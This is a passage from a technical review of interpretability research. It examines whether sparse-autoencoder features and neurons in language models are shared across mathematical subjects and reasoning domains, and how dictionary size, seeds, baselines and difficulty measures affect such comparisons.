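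A cue can also matter because the model's output becomes part of its input. Once the model has written "wait", a correction is likely to follow, so a feature that promotes the word can change the solution. Ablating such a feature might harm performance in both geometry and number theory, as hypothesis (a), the general core, predicts for a reasoning feature. An intervention that works in both subjects therefore doesn't rule out a shared habit of wording. Ma and colleagues accept that a feature may respond to a mixture of cue and reasoning, and that reasoning may be spread over many features, none of which would pass their test alone.

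*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) reports features that depend less on wording. Its SAEs work on chunks of text instead of single tokens. For relations such as planning, backtracking and induction, the paper fixes one feature and a detection threshold in advance, then tests them on passages rewritten either to keep the relation without the words that usually signal it or to keep the words without the relation. One chunk-level SAE detected backtracking in 66% of passages without the usual words, while two token-level SAEs detected it in under 5%. This suggests that some of the failures in Ma and colleagues' study come from looking at one token at a time, since a decision to backtrack may be visible only over a sentence or two.

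### Topic and notation

Wording can also make features look specialised. Ma and colleagues selected 100 features using hard mathematics problems and 100 using general questions. In the Gemma 3 models, the two lists shared between 11 and 32 features (a Jaccard similarity of 0.06 to 0.19). This is more than chance, since two random lists of 100 from a dictionary of 16,384 would share fewer than one feature on average. Most of the features on both lists appear to follow phrasing, and the two datasets have different styles, so the limited overlap doesn't show that mathematics uses mostly separate reasoning features.

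Two forum posts offer weak evidence for the same conclusion. *Untangling an AI model's semantic associations* describes a search for "specialist" features in GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, using 70 texts in seven categories. The mathematics specialist was active on +, =, ^ and /, and the Python specialist mainly on the "):" that ends a function definition. Both were also active wherever these symbols appeared in other categories. An automated filter on the forum LessWrong rejected the post for relying on a language model, and the post's claims are mostly limited to GPT-2 Small.

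The follow-up, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, used 688 texts in matched sets, most of which express the same content in three forms that differ in how many symbols they use. If specialists followed content, the forms should have shared most of them. The average overlap was 0.15 in GPT-2 Small and 0.18 in Gemma 2 9B, and about a third of the pairs shared no specialists. Across all features together, texts on the same topic did resemble each other more than texts on different topics, so the features carried information about content. However, the most selective features mostly followed notation.

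If rewriting one idea in different notation can lower the overlap to 0.18, then an overlap of 0.18 between geometry and number theory is weak evidence that the model reasons differently in the two subjects.

The choice of examples can also hide a general feature. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) studied answerability, a model's ability to recognise whether it has enough information to answer a question. Answerability takes different forms in different kinds of text. A passage may omit the date a question asks for, or a maths problem may ask for n × t without giving a value for t.

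Heindrich and colleagues searched dictionaries of 131,000 features for Gemma 2, using 2,000 reading-comprehension questions. The best features were about 80% accurate on new questions of the same kind. They then tested these features on four other datasets. Several features from the later of the two layers they examined worked well on equations, and a few worked on questions about celebrities and on a second reading-comprehension set. The features did badly on yes/no questions. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original kind of question but not on the others.

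At the earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found good features for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the original search had instead returned features that suited its own examples. The uneven transfer therefore need not mean that the model recognises missing information separately in each setting. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained directly on the activations, also transferred unevenly, so the problem is not confined to SAEs.

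The same thing could easily happen with olympiad problems, though answerability is only loosely related to solving them. A search on geometry problems could return a feature for missing a degenerate triangle but not a more general feature for missing a special case. Searching again in number theory and testing the features from both searches in both subjects would reduce that risk.

### Splitting and absorption

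The size of the dictionary can split a general feature even when the wording is perfectly controlled. Suppose a model uses one direction, u, whenever it introduces an auxiliary object, such as an extra point in geometry or a new variable for the greatest common divisor of two numbers in number theory. Suppose also that direction g is present throughout geometry and direction n throughout number theory, and that u, g and n have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. When the model introduces an object, its activation is u + g in geometry and u + n in number theory.

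A small dictionary might have features for u ("introduce an auxiliary object"), g (geometry) and n (number theory). It rebuilds each activation from two features with a value of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A larger dictionary can have one feature in the direction of u + g and another in the direction of u + n. Each activation then needs only one feature, with a value of √2, and the penalty drops to about 1.41λ. The larger dictionary has split u into a geometry version and a number-theory version, so the overlap between the two subjects on these tokens falls from 1/3 to 0 even though the model hasn't changed.

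That is feature splitting, and feature absorption is easier to miss. Suppose the dictionary gains a feature for introducing an object in geometry (u + g) but none for introducing one in number theory (u + n). The general feature for introducing an object (u) remains, but it is now inactive in geometry and still active in number theory, so it looks like a specialised number-theory feature. In a simpler case, a feature for words that start with S is inactive on "short" because a separate feature for "short" has taken over.

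*A is for Absorption* (2024), by Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, measured both effects with features for the first letters of words. To detect splitting, it compared a classifier that uses one dictionary feature with a classifier that uses two. If the second is much more accurate, the dictionary has probably split the concept. In one Gemma 2 dictionary, this happened for L but not for N. Both effects were more common in dictionaries that allow fewer active features per token, and absorption was also more common in larger dictionaries.

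Researchers could run the same test for the auxiliary object by labeling the tokens where a solution in either subject introduces one, then training the two classifiers on the mixture. If one feature is enough, the dictionary has a general feature. If it takes two and each covers one subject, researchers would need to check whether a smaller dictionary has a single feature for both.

### Do larger dictionaries always split features?

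Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that features don't keep splitting without limit as dictionaries grow. If they did, any general feature would disappear in a large enough dictionary. They assume that a model's representations are sums of a fixed set of basic features, with only a few present in any text. Under further conditions on the data, they prove that a suitably sparse dictionary recovers the most common of these features first, and that larger dictionaries keep them while adding rarer ones.

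The tests used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionaries grew and then came back. In a dictionary of 512 features, one feature was active on 96% of inputs starting with "ab" and 88% of those starting with "ap". In a dictionary of 2,048, the closest equivalent was active on only 24% and 34%, because narrower features for "ab" and "ap" were active instead. In much larger dictionaries, a broad feature for "a" reappeared.

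The dip went away when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones. In the auxiliary-object example, a dictionary that can use two active features is less likely to merge u with g. Researchers therefore need to vary the number of active features as well as dictionary size, or they may mistake the effect of a tight limit on active features for a property of the model.

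These results are encouraging for the search for general features, but embedding models don't write solutions, and about 30% of the directions did not persist. A growing dictionary can also lower overlap without splitting the general features. If it keeps them and adds rarer features for each subject, overlap falls, just as it does when hard problems add content features. Researchers can compare overlaps only when they come from dictionaries of the same size.

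Some features may span several dimensions rather than a single direction. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs on points around a circle, which takes two dimensions to describe. Larger SAEs covered the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. In a simulation, one common feature of this kind took up so much of the dictionary that 100 million SAE features represented only 3 million features of the data. If a model's confidence in its current approach were represented this way, and geometry and number theory problems tended to fall on different arcs, an SAE would split one shared quantity into several features that look specialised by subject. It is unclear whether this happens in real models. The SAEs divided the shape less finely when the points also varied in their distance from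 the centre.

### Training data and random seeds

A dictionary learns the distinctions that help it reconstruct a model's activations on its training text. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs for two Gemma 2 models on 195,000 medical questions and answers, and compared them with general-purpose SAEs of the same size for the same models. The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variation in activations and had features for concepts as narrow as infectious mononucleosis.

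A dictionary trained on medicine does better on medicine, as expected, but this adds to the concern that a dictionary trained only on mathematics may separate subjects that a broader one treats together. A general dictionary can cause the opposite error. If geometry is rare in its training data, it may represent a geometry problem mostly with broad features that it also uses elsewhere, and the model will seem to rely on a general core. In the embedding models, Peng and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. A feature that appears in both a general and a specialised dictionary is therefore a better candidate than one that appears in only one.

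Two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ if their training starts from different random values, which are set by a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Top-K dictionaries varied more than those trained with the ‖z‖₁ penalty. They concluded that researchers should treat a dictionary as a useful way to break up activations, not as the definitive list of features the model uses.

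The features that change with the seed differ systematically from those that reappear, however. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an independently trained dictionary. The stable features accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns. Keeping only features that reappear across several seeds should therefore also remove some that merely follow wording. It won't remove a feature for "wait", because the word is common enough that most dictionaries probably have one.

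An unstable feature can still reflect something real. Gerasimov and colleagues found that different seeds may divide the same small group of dimensions in different ways. Training might produce separate features for u, g and n with one seed, and merged features for u + g and u + n with another. Neither set would reappear reliably, although both describe the same activations. For such features, comparing or ablating the whole group of directions makes more sense than arguing about whether one of them is general.

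### Random baselines

Some overlap between subjects would appear even if the model shared no reasoning between them. Suppose geometry and number theory each activate 2,000 features in a dictionary of 16,384. If these were random selections, the subjects would share about 244 features, for an overlap of 0.07. But some features are active on almost any text, such as those for punctuation or common words. If both subjects activate the same 1,000 of these and their other features are random, they share about 1,065 features, and the resulting overlap of 0.36 is not evidence of shared reasoning.

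For a useful control, researchers therefore need to compare each proposed reasoning feature with a random feature that is active about as often and as strongly, measuring both in the same way. Interventions need the same control, because removing any strong feature may harm the model's performance. Venhoff and colleagues used this kind of control in their hybrid-model experiment, replacing some of the vectors with random directions.

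A stricter control replaces the trained dictionary with a random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by Korznikov and colleagues, similarly compares SAEs with random baselines. If a dictionary of random directions produced the same pattern of sharing between geometry and number theory, the pattern would come from the activations as a whole or from the way researchers measure overlap, not from the learned features.

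### A checklist for general and specialised features

Before calling a feature general or specialised, researchers should check it against:

- Several dictionary sizes, each with more than one limit on active features. If a feature is general in a small dictionary and splits by subject in a larger one, the split needs separate evidence from interventions on the model.
- Several seeds, and where possible both general and subject-specific training data. If the feature itself doesn't reappear, the group of directions around it might.
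- Paraphrased and symbol-matched problems. The triangle problem with sides 8, 15 and 17 can also be stated as finding the distance from (15, 0) to (0, 4), which keeps the geometry and changes the notation. Conversely, x² + y² = 25 can describe a circle whose radius the solver must find, or an equation whose integer solutions the solver must count. A feature for geometric content should be active on both versions of the triangle problem and distinguish the two uses of the equation.
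- Random features with similar frequency and strength, in both the overlap measurements and the interventions. The candidates should differ clearly from these in every subject where a researcher claims they matter.

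## Measuring how much reasoning domains share

Several research groups have identified the components a model uses for different kinds of task and counted how many are used for more than one kind. They mostly studied neurons instead of SAE features, which avoids the problems of dictionary size and seeds. However, a shared neuron may represent something different in each domain.

### The Jaccard index and its chance level

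The overlap between two lists, or Jaccard index, is the number of items on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so it depends on how long the lists are. If geometry has 100 important neurons and number theory has 1,000, the overlap is only 0.1 even when all 100 geometry neurons are also on the number theory list. Researchers therefore usually select the same fraction p of neurons for every task.

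If both lists are random, a given neuron is on both with probability p² and on at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore about

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

The overlap expected by chance is 0.05% for lists of the top 0.1% of neurons, 2.6% for the top 5%, and 5.3% for the top 10%. So an overlap of 3% is about what chance would produce for lists of the top 6%, but 60 times the chance level for lists of the top 0.1%.

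### Four domains in six models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) compared 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The tasks cover four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. This division comes from neuroscience, where each domain corresponds to a different network in the human brain.

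Each task consists of minimal pairs, or pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers. One arithmetic pair is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. In a physical pair, someone points a flashlight at charcoal, which absorbs the light, or at a steel blade, which reflects it. In a social pair, Ali has just won or lost a competition, and the model must say how Ali feels. Han and colleagues kept only pairs on which the model got both answers right, and dropped tasks where it got both right on less than 60% of pairs.

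They then looked for the neurons that make the difference between the two answers. The direct way would be to give one neuron the activation it has on the other problem, run the model again, and repeat this for every neuron. Qwen2.5-32B has 1.77 million neurons in its multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of each layer that process every token separately, so this would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the result for all neurons at once:

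score = (activation on original − activation on alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 on 86 + 15 and 0.5 on 86 + 16, and each unit of activation raises the logit of 101 by 0.4 relative to the logit of 102. Its score is 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so replacing the 2.0 with 0.5 should lower the preference for 101 by about 0.6. A neuron that responds very differently to the two problems but has no influence on the answer scores zero. The estimate is accurate only if the effect is roughly proportional to the change in activation.

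For each task, Han and colleagues added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the top 0.1% of neurons. The average overlap between these sets of neurons was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Overlap was higher within domains in every model. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone gave four groups that largely matched the four domains.

To test whether the neurons matter, the researchers ablated the top neurons for one task while the model did another. For example, they could take the top neurons for addition and run the model on 666 / 18, but give those neurons the activations they have on 486 / 18. If division depends on the same neurons, the model should tend to answer 27 instead of 37. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when both tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5 points when they were in different domains.

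| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy drop within domain | Accuracy drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Formal reasoning has the most tasks, so it accounts for about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average same-domain overlap would be 11.4% and the average accuracy drop would be 19.1 points. The evidence is weakest for social reasoning, where the difference between the two accuracy drops was not statistically significant.

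The size of the drops also depends on the type of ablation. Swapping in activations from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this reduced performance within formal reasoning by 32.9 points, while setting the same neurons to their average values reduced it by 8.0 points and setting them to zero reduced it by 6.2. With the two milder methods, the average drop in other domains was under one point, so the separation between domains doesn't depend on the harsher method.

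### Is 3% a little or a lot?

In Qwen2.5-32B, the top 0.1% is about 1,770 neurons. The average overlap is 12.4% between tasks in the same domain, or about 390 shared neurons, and 2.6% between tasks in different domains, or about 90. Two random lists of this size would share about two. So tasks in different domains have mostly separate top neurons, but share far more than they would by chance.

Part of this excess comes from where the neurons are. Han and colleagues found that the top neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers. If they all lay in one quarter of the network, the effective p would be 0.4% and the chance level 0.2%, so 3.0% would be only 15 times chance. Clustering by layer can't explain the whole 3.0%, because the neurons would then have to come from about one fifty-eighth of the network, or roughly a single layer of Qwen2.5-32B, and they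 clearly span more than that.

Neurons in the same layer aren't equally likely to be selected either, since some probably influence the next token in almost any task. As with features, a better baseline would use random neurons with similar activations and gradients. The study's significance test shuffles the tasks' domain labels, so it shows that overlap is higher within domains than across them, but not how much of the 3.0% reflects shared reasoning.

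### Topic, answer format and a model that can't reason

Tasks in the same domain share vocabulary as well as reasoning. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, and social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on GPT-2 Small, which handles the language tasks but fails the others. It answered both problems correctly in 77% of language pairs and in 3% to 9% of pairs in the three reasoning domains. The reasoning scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing because GPT-2 usually preferred the same answer to both problems in a pair.

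Overlap in GPT-2 was 2.7 times higher within domains than across them. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and the difference was only borderline significant. The paper calls GPT-2's effect an order of magnitude weaker than that of any large model, but its own figures give a Cohen's d of 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models. The comparison suggests that the datasets alone don't produce the pattern. But it doesn't fully separate reasoning from topic, because a model that can't reason about physical situations probably also represents them in less detail.

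As a more direct control, Han and colleagues measured prompt similarity in four ways. They grouped the tasks by each measure and compared the groups with the four domains, using a score on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Grouping by neuron overlap scored 0.78. The best prompt measure, based on sentence embeddings, scored 0.39, and the worst, based on Qwen's own token embeddings, scored 0.04. In a regression that included prompt similarity, being in the same domain still predicted higher neuron overlap, but the coefficient was much smaller with sentence embeddings (0.14) than with the other three measures (0.38 to 0.47). Similar meaning therefore seems to explain some of the higher overlap within domains, but not all of it.

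None of these controls covers answer format. Attribution patching was applied at the last token before the answer, where neurons that help produce a number or a particular kind of word are likely to matter. All nine arithmetic tasks end in a number, and seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template with two worked examples. Format can't be the whole explanation, because formal reasoning also includes syllogisms answered with yes or no and programs that print words. Still, comparing arithmetic questions that have yes/no answers with physical questions that have numerical ones would be useful.

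### Arithmetic, logic and code

For the question of whether geometry and number theory share features, sharing within formal reasoning is more relevant than the gap between arithmetic and social reasoning. Han and colleagues report that mathematics and code tasks share substantially more neurons with each other than with tasks in other domains, but they give the 14.2% average only for formal reasoning as a whole. It covers the 190 pairs formed by nine arithmetic, four logic and seven code tasks. Both tasks come from the same group in 63 pairs and from different groups in the other 127. If the same-group pairs had an average overlap of 30%, for example, the others would average only 6.4%. The 14.2% is therefore compatible with a common core for formal reasoning, but also with a considerable split between arithmetic, logic and code.

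The tasks are also much simpler than competition problems. The closest they come to algebra is an equation like 19u + 14 = 413. The model must answer without writing any reasoning, so it has no opportunity to plan, change approach or check a special case.

### Components found from whole solutions

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, introduced a method that uses whole solutions, integrated policy gradient. The model attempts a problem several times, and each attempt receives a reward, either for a correct answer or from a separate model that judges quality. The method converts the reward into an advantage A, the amount by which it exceeds the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four attempts are correct, the correct ones have A = 1 and the others A = −1. In simplified notation, a component's score for one attempt is

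score = sum over tokens of h × g × A

Here h is the component's activation and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the token the model wrote, averaged as the activation increases from zero to h. A component scores highly if its activity makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. The components are either SAE features or single coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Li and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but they differ from the MLP neurons in the modularity study.

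The selected features matter for mathematics. Ablating the top SAE features in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lowered its accuracy on MATH-500 from 63.0% to 28.8%, while ablating random ones lowered it to 59.8%. On a general instruction-following test, ablating the selected features did no more harm than ablating random ones.

Li and colleagues then located coordinates separately on four sets of problems, including grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), MATH-500 and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They measured the overlap between each pair of lists with the Dice coefficient, which is the number of shared coordinates divided by the average length of the two lists. Overlap was highest between GSM8K and MATH-500, at 0.69, and lowest between GSM8K and GPQA, at 0.50. These values correspond to Jaccard overlaps of 0.53 and 0.33.

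Random selections had a Dice coefficient of 0.08 to 0.14. The expected coefficient for random lists equals the fraction of all coordinates on each list, so the lists seem to have contained about a tenth of them. The Jaccard index expected by chance is then about 0.05, and the measured overlaps are six to ten times that. Sharing is high, but the baseline has the same weakness as before. The score is multiplied by the activation, so a coordinate with large values on almost any text is more likely to appear on every list.

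Similar phrasing may also contribute. One of the selected SAE features is most active on "the answer" in "Therefore, the answer is 14", and solutions in many subjects end with similar wording. Other features are most active during arithmetic or at the start of a plan.

### Interventions that carry over to other domains

Li and colleagues tested whether these components affect performance in other domains by amplifying components located using one benchmark while the model worked on another. They compared this with amplifying the most active components and with adding a control vector, which is a steering vector from the first benchmark. The table shows accuracy in percent.

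| Located on → tested on | Unmodified model | Policy-gradient components | Most active components | Control vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 → GSM8K | 82.4 | 84.1 | 82.9 | 83.4 |
| MATH-500 → HumanEval (programming) | 11.6 | 21.3 | 12.8 | 14.0 |
| HumanEval → CSQA (commonsense questions) | 21.1 | 22.7 | 20.0 | 21.0 |

On GSM8K, components from MATH-500 helped almost as much as those located on GSM8K itself, which gave a score of 84.6%. In the most striking result, the model solved 35 of 164 programming problems instead of 19. However, it was specially trained for mathematics and started from a very low programming score. It may have failed many of these problems because it did not write its answer as a working function, in which case the gain could come from better formatting. The commonsense result shows very little, because the unmodified model was barely better than guessing among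 the five options.

One test of cross-domain steering uses the control vector, which is the main direction separating step-by-step reasoning prompts that the model succeeded on from strings of random letters. A vector from MATH-500 added one point on GSM8K and four solved problems on HumanEval, but a vector from HumanEval did not improve results on the commonsense questions. The contrast is so broad that the vector may represent ordinary text as much as reasoning. The hybrid model of Venhoff and colleagues gives better evidence that steering carries over between subjects, although more than half of its gain came from the general vector.

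### Attention and MLP neurons

The amount of sharing also differs between the parts of a layer. Each layer has an MLP and an attention module, which moves information between tokens. In *RACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared neurons in both, counting each channel of the attention module's output as one neuron.

Their score measures how much a neuron contributes to what its module adds to the residual stream. Suppose one neuron adds (3, 1) and another adds (1, −1). The second coordinates cancel, leaving a total of (4, 0), so only the first coordinate counts and the neurons score 3 and 1. A neuron ranks highly if its score is high on average and varies little from token to token. The ranking requires no gradients, but it doesn't measure whether a neuron affects the answer.

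Wang and colleagues selected the top 1% of neurons in each layer of Qwen3-4B for each of three domains: MATH-500, Python programming and WikiText-2, a collection of plain text. They divided the number of neurons on all three lists by the number on at least one. The result was 0.264 for attention neurons and 0.085 for MLP neurons, compared with about 0.00003 for random lists of the same size. With the top 10%, the figures were 0.258 and 0.137. Because they selected neurons within each layer, clustering in particular layers can't explain this sharing.

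But a neuron on all three lists must also be among the top neurons for plain text. The 0.264 therefore mostly reflects attention modules using many of the same channels for any kind of text. To find sharing specific to reasoning, we need neurons that matter for both mathematics and code but not for plain text.

The ablation experiments come closer to this. Wang and colleagues removed the top plain-text neurons from the mathematics and code lists, then ablated the top 1% of what remained. They measured the change in perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well.

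| Ablated neurons | Code | Mathematics | Plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, selected for code | +77% | +24% | +3% |
| MLP, selected for mathematics | +25% | +129% | +3% |
| Attention, selected for code | +6% | +6% | −2% |
| Attention, selected for mathematics | +5% | +7% | −3% |

The MLP neurons are partly specialised. Those selected for mathematics have their largest effect on mathematics, but their effect on code is about ten times their effect on plain text. The attention neurons affect mathematics and code almost equally, although their effects are small. This is some of the better evidence that mathematics and code share components that ordinary prose doesn't use. These components may support reasoning, but they could instead process digits, brackets and other symbols common to both.

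Accuracy shows a similar pattern. Ablating the MLP neurons selected for code almost eliminated correct programs on the benchmark used to select those neurons. Accuracy also fell from 94.4% to 85.4% on MATH-500 and from 87.3% to 75.1% on another set of competition problems, but it rose slightly on a test of general knowledge.

Another result from the same study suggests that such drops don't necessarily mean lost ability. When Wang and colleagues ablated only five code-selected MLP neurons per layer, without first removing the plain-text neurons, accuracy fell from 83.5% to zero on one programming benchmark but only from 82.3% to 74.3% on another. A model that could no longer program would hardly have scored 74.3% on the second benchmark, so the ablation more likely disrupted something specific to how the first presents problems or expects answers.

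### Why the studies give different answers

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from how many components the researchers select. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with four thresholds, shown here with the chance level for each:

| Neurons selected | Chance overlap | Same domain | Different domains | Same ÷ different | Different ÷ chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 0.025% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 96 |
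| Top 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 60 |
| Top 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 9 |
| Top 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 4 |

With the top 5%, tasks in different domains share almost as much as tasks in the same domain. Ablation shows the same trend. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating the top 0.1% for a task in one domain lowered scores in other domains by an average of 2.0 points, and ablating the top 5% lowered them by 16.6.

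Both results can be true of one model. Suppose two domains each depend strongly on 5 neurons of their own and moderately on the same 45. If researchers select the top 5 for each domain, the overlap is zero. If they select the top 50, the overlap is 45 shared neurons out of 55, or 0.82. The strongest neurons are specialised and the next strongest are general, so neither number alone describes the model. The modularity study's top 0.1% mainly reflects the specialised neurons, while the much longer lists of Li and colleagues include many of the general ones.

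Measured overlap also depends on which units are compared. Many neurons can write to the same direction in the residual stream. If one set of neurons detects special cases in geometry and a separate set detects them in number theory, but both activate the same "check this case" direction, the two domains share the feature without sharing any of those neurons. Low neuron overlap therefore doesn't rule out general features. High overlap between residual stream coordinates is also less surprising than high overlap between neurons, because Li and colleagues' main model has only 1,536 coordinates and every layer uses them all.

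Even on a single dataset, the choice of method changes which coordinates are selected. On MATH-500, Li and colleagues compared their selection with coordinates found by ablating random groups and measuring the loss of accuracy. With lists of about 5% of the coordinates, the two methods agreed on 30.5%, compared with 6.4% for a random selection. That is a Jaccard overlap of only 0.18 between two lists that are supposed to describe the same thing. Comparing overlaps from different studies is therefore almost meaningless.

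Differences between the tasks may explain the rest. A model that must answer 86 + 15 immediately needs arithmetic but no planning or backtracking. Over a whole written solution, it also has to organise its work and detect when it is finished, and these processes are similar in every subject. Under hypothesis (c), the division of labour, we'd expect immediate answers to show mostly separate content and written solutions to show more shared process. The results fit this pattern, but none of these studies compared the two kinds of task using the same model and the same units, so the difference could equally come from thresholds and methods.

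### Subjects within mathematics

Comparisons between mathematics and other domains provide little evidence about subjects within mathematics. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, looked for divisions within mathematics without choosing the subjects in advance. They averaged a model's activations over each mathematical solution in a large collection, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the solutions differ most, then the perpendicular direction along which they differ next most, and so on. To interpret a direction, they gave a language model the solutions at its two ends.

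In Llama 3 8B, the main direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual arguments about discrete objects, such as graphs and coverings. In Qwen2.5-3B, it ran from calculus to combinatorial proofs about strategies in games. Some of Llama's other directions separated short answers from long proofs, or rigorous arguments from speculative ones. So a model's activations vary with both the subject of a solution and its style of reasoning. The two aren't fully separate, because the solutions at opposite ends of the main direction differ both in topic and in how much they calculate.

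The method is biased towards differences between subjects. It subtracts the average activation before looking for directions, which removes any general feature that is equally active in every solution. Averaging over a whole solution also weakens brief steps. If a model checks special cases in only 2% of its tokens, a checking feature contributes 2% of its usual strength to the average, while notation and topic are present almost throughout. If geometry and number theory were at opposite ends of a direction, that would show that the model represents their solutions differently, but it would do so even if it used the same reasoning features in both.

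Interventions can also help measure how much reasoning domains share. Kang and colleagues used the same directions for steering and report gains of up to 4.8% on MATH-500 when the model had eight attempts per problem. Across 20 directions, counting the two ends separately, the effect of steering had a correlation of 0.68 with how useful the corresponding solutions were as training data, so the directions have some connection to what the model can do. To test for specialisation, researchers could steer towards the calculus end and compare the gains by subject, which MATH-500 labels. A specialised direction should help mainly with calculus-like problems, while a general one should help about equally with all of them.

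Mixture-of-experts models offer another way to compare subjects. A layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Researchers can record which experts the model uses for geometry and for number theory without training a dictionary. If the router picks 8 of 128 experts, the overlap expected by chance is 3.2%.

An expert is a large unit, however, so two subjects might use the same expert but different neurons inside it. As with features, the comparison would also need problems with matched notation, since the router may respond to symbols such as "∠" or "≡". Developers also usually train routers to use all experts about equally, which can affect how subjects are divided between them. Han and colleagues mention a model by AlKhamissi and colleagues whose experts are designed to specialise along the lines of human brain networks. It reasons about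 as well as it did before the specialisation. That suggests a model can reason well with separate parts for different domains, but not that ordinary training would separate geometry from number theory.

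## Comparing easy and hard problems

To find out whether subjects share fewer reasoning features as problems get harder, researchers need to compare the overlap between subjects on easy problems with the overlap on hard ones. The comparison depends on how they define difficulty, and the usual measures of difficulty often conflict.

### Four measures of difficulty

The first measure of difficulty is a rating assigned by people. In the collection of competition math problems by Hendrycks and colleagues, every problem has a level from 1 to 5 and belongs to one of seven subjects.

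A cruder measure of difficulty is the contest a problem came from. Cheng and colleagues treated problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) as easy, AIME problems as medium and olympiad problems as hard. But a problem's source isn't always clear. Cheng and colleagues describe DeepMath-103K, a collection of 103,000 problems, as coming mainly from a question-and-answer website, while *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it as coming from olympiads.

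The third measure is a named model's pass rate, which is uncertain when researchers sample only a few attempts. With a true pass rate of 50%, the standard error is 22 percentage points for five attempts and 7 points for fifty. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 17% chance of failing all five attempts. A set of problems that the model failed five times out of five will therefore include some that it can often solve.

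The definition of success also matters. For the same problem, the chance that at least one of five attempts is correct is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The chance that the correct answer wins a vote among the five is 16% if all the wrong attempts give the same answer, and 47% if they all give different answers.

Item response theory (IRT), which comes from educational testing, estimates the difficulty of problems and the ability of solvers together. In its simplest form, a solver of ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

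1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Two problems can have the same pass rate but differ in difficulty if the students who tried them differ in ability. For example, if students of ability 0 pass one problem 50% of the time and students of ability 1 pass another 50% of the time, the difficulties are 0 and 1. A student of ability 0 would solve the second problem only 27% of the time.

Problems that are hard for people aren't always hard for a model. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of difficulty in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, using American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems with item response theory (IRT) scores from students' results. They trained linear probes on activations from just before the model started its answer. The probes' predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with human difficulty, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own pass rate. For GPT-OSS-20B,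 an open-weight OpenAI model with three reasoning settings, the correlation with pass rate fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. The correlation between the probe's predictions of the model's difficulty and human difficulty also fell, from about 0.65 to about 0.45.

Some of this decline may be a measurement problem, because Lugoloobi and colleagues sampled only five attempts per problem from GPT-OSS-20B, too few to rank problems that the model almost always solves. However, *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025) had already found across 60 models that difficulty for humans is much easier to read from activations than difficulty derived from models' results.

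### Hard for which model?

At its high setting, GPT-OSS-20B solved 28 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems (93.3%) by majority vote over five attempts. Other models in the same comparison scored as low as 40%. The distilled Llama that Galichin and colleagues steered solved about half of AIME 2024. The AIME is therefore a reasonable set of hard problems for many of the models studied with SAEs, but not for stronger ones. The AutoFyn report describes a 2026 model that completed a whole IMO.

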